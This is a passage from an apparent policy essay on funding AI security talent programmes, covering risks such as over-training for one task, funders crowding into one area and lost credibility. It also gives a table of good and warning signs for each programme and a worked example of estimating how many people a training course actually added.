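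Fast programmes also tend to train people for whichever task is most urgent. One such task is checking AI-written bug reports, and PHP's team already uses a model to group them. A programme that teaches only this could produce 200 people for a job that needs 20 by the time they finish. Learning to understand and repair a large program takes longer, but people who can do this can move to other work when the task changes.

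Funders can crowd into fashionable problems, and a published shortlist may make this worse. If ten funders each support five people on rogue deployments, the area will grow from at most five people to around 50, perhaps before anyone has worked out what they should do. Funders can avoid this by telling each other about planned grants and recounting the people in the area before a second round.

The last risk is losing credibility. A funder who recruits security chiefs by promising a wave of AI attacks in 2027 will find it hard to approach them again if 2027 is quiet. Trainees who gave up good jobs may also feel misled. It is safer to recruit for problems that people can already see, such as OpenSSL's inbox or AI agents with too much access. The same people will be there to help if the worst forecasts prove right.

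### Signs that a programme is working

The numbers of courses, graduates and grants show only that a funder has spent its money. These signs are harder to produce without real progress:

| Programme | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Support for maintainers | Serious flaws wait less time for a fix, and maintainers ask for the support to continue | More reports, but no more fixes |
| Moving experienced people | They are still doing the new work after a year, and their old teams have coped | AI companies hire people from each other at higher pay |
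| Short training | Employers outside the programme give graduates responsible work | Most graduates go on to another course |
| New organisations | An AI company or public body uses what they built | Reports that mainly other grant recipients read |
| Government reserve | An unannounced exercise gets cleared people working within days | A long list of names that nobody has tested |

Even when a training programme's graduates do well, the programme may have contributed little. Suppose a $1 million course admits 20 of its 60 applicants, and a year later 12 of them work in AI security. If nine of the next 20 applicants, whom the course narrowly rejected, also found such work, the course probably added only about three people. The cost per person added would then be about $333,000, rather than the $83,000 we get by counting all 12. The true number added may be even lower, since the admitted group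 was slightly stronger to begin with.

That could still be a good price for three engineers who can protect a frontier model, but not for three people who check reports that a model will soon check instead. Following up with rejected applicants costs little, and a funder can make it a condition of the first grant.
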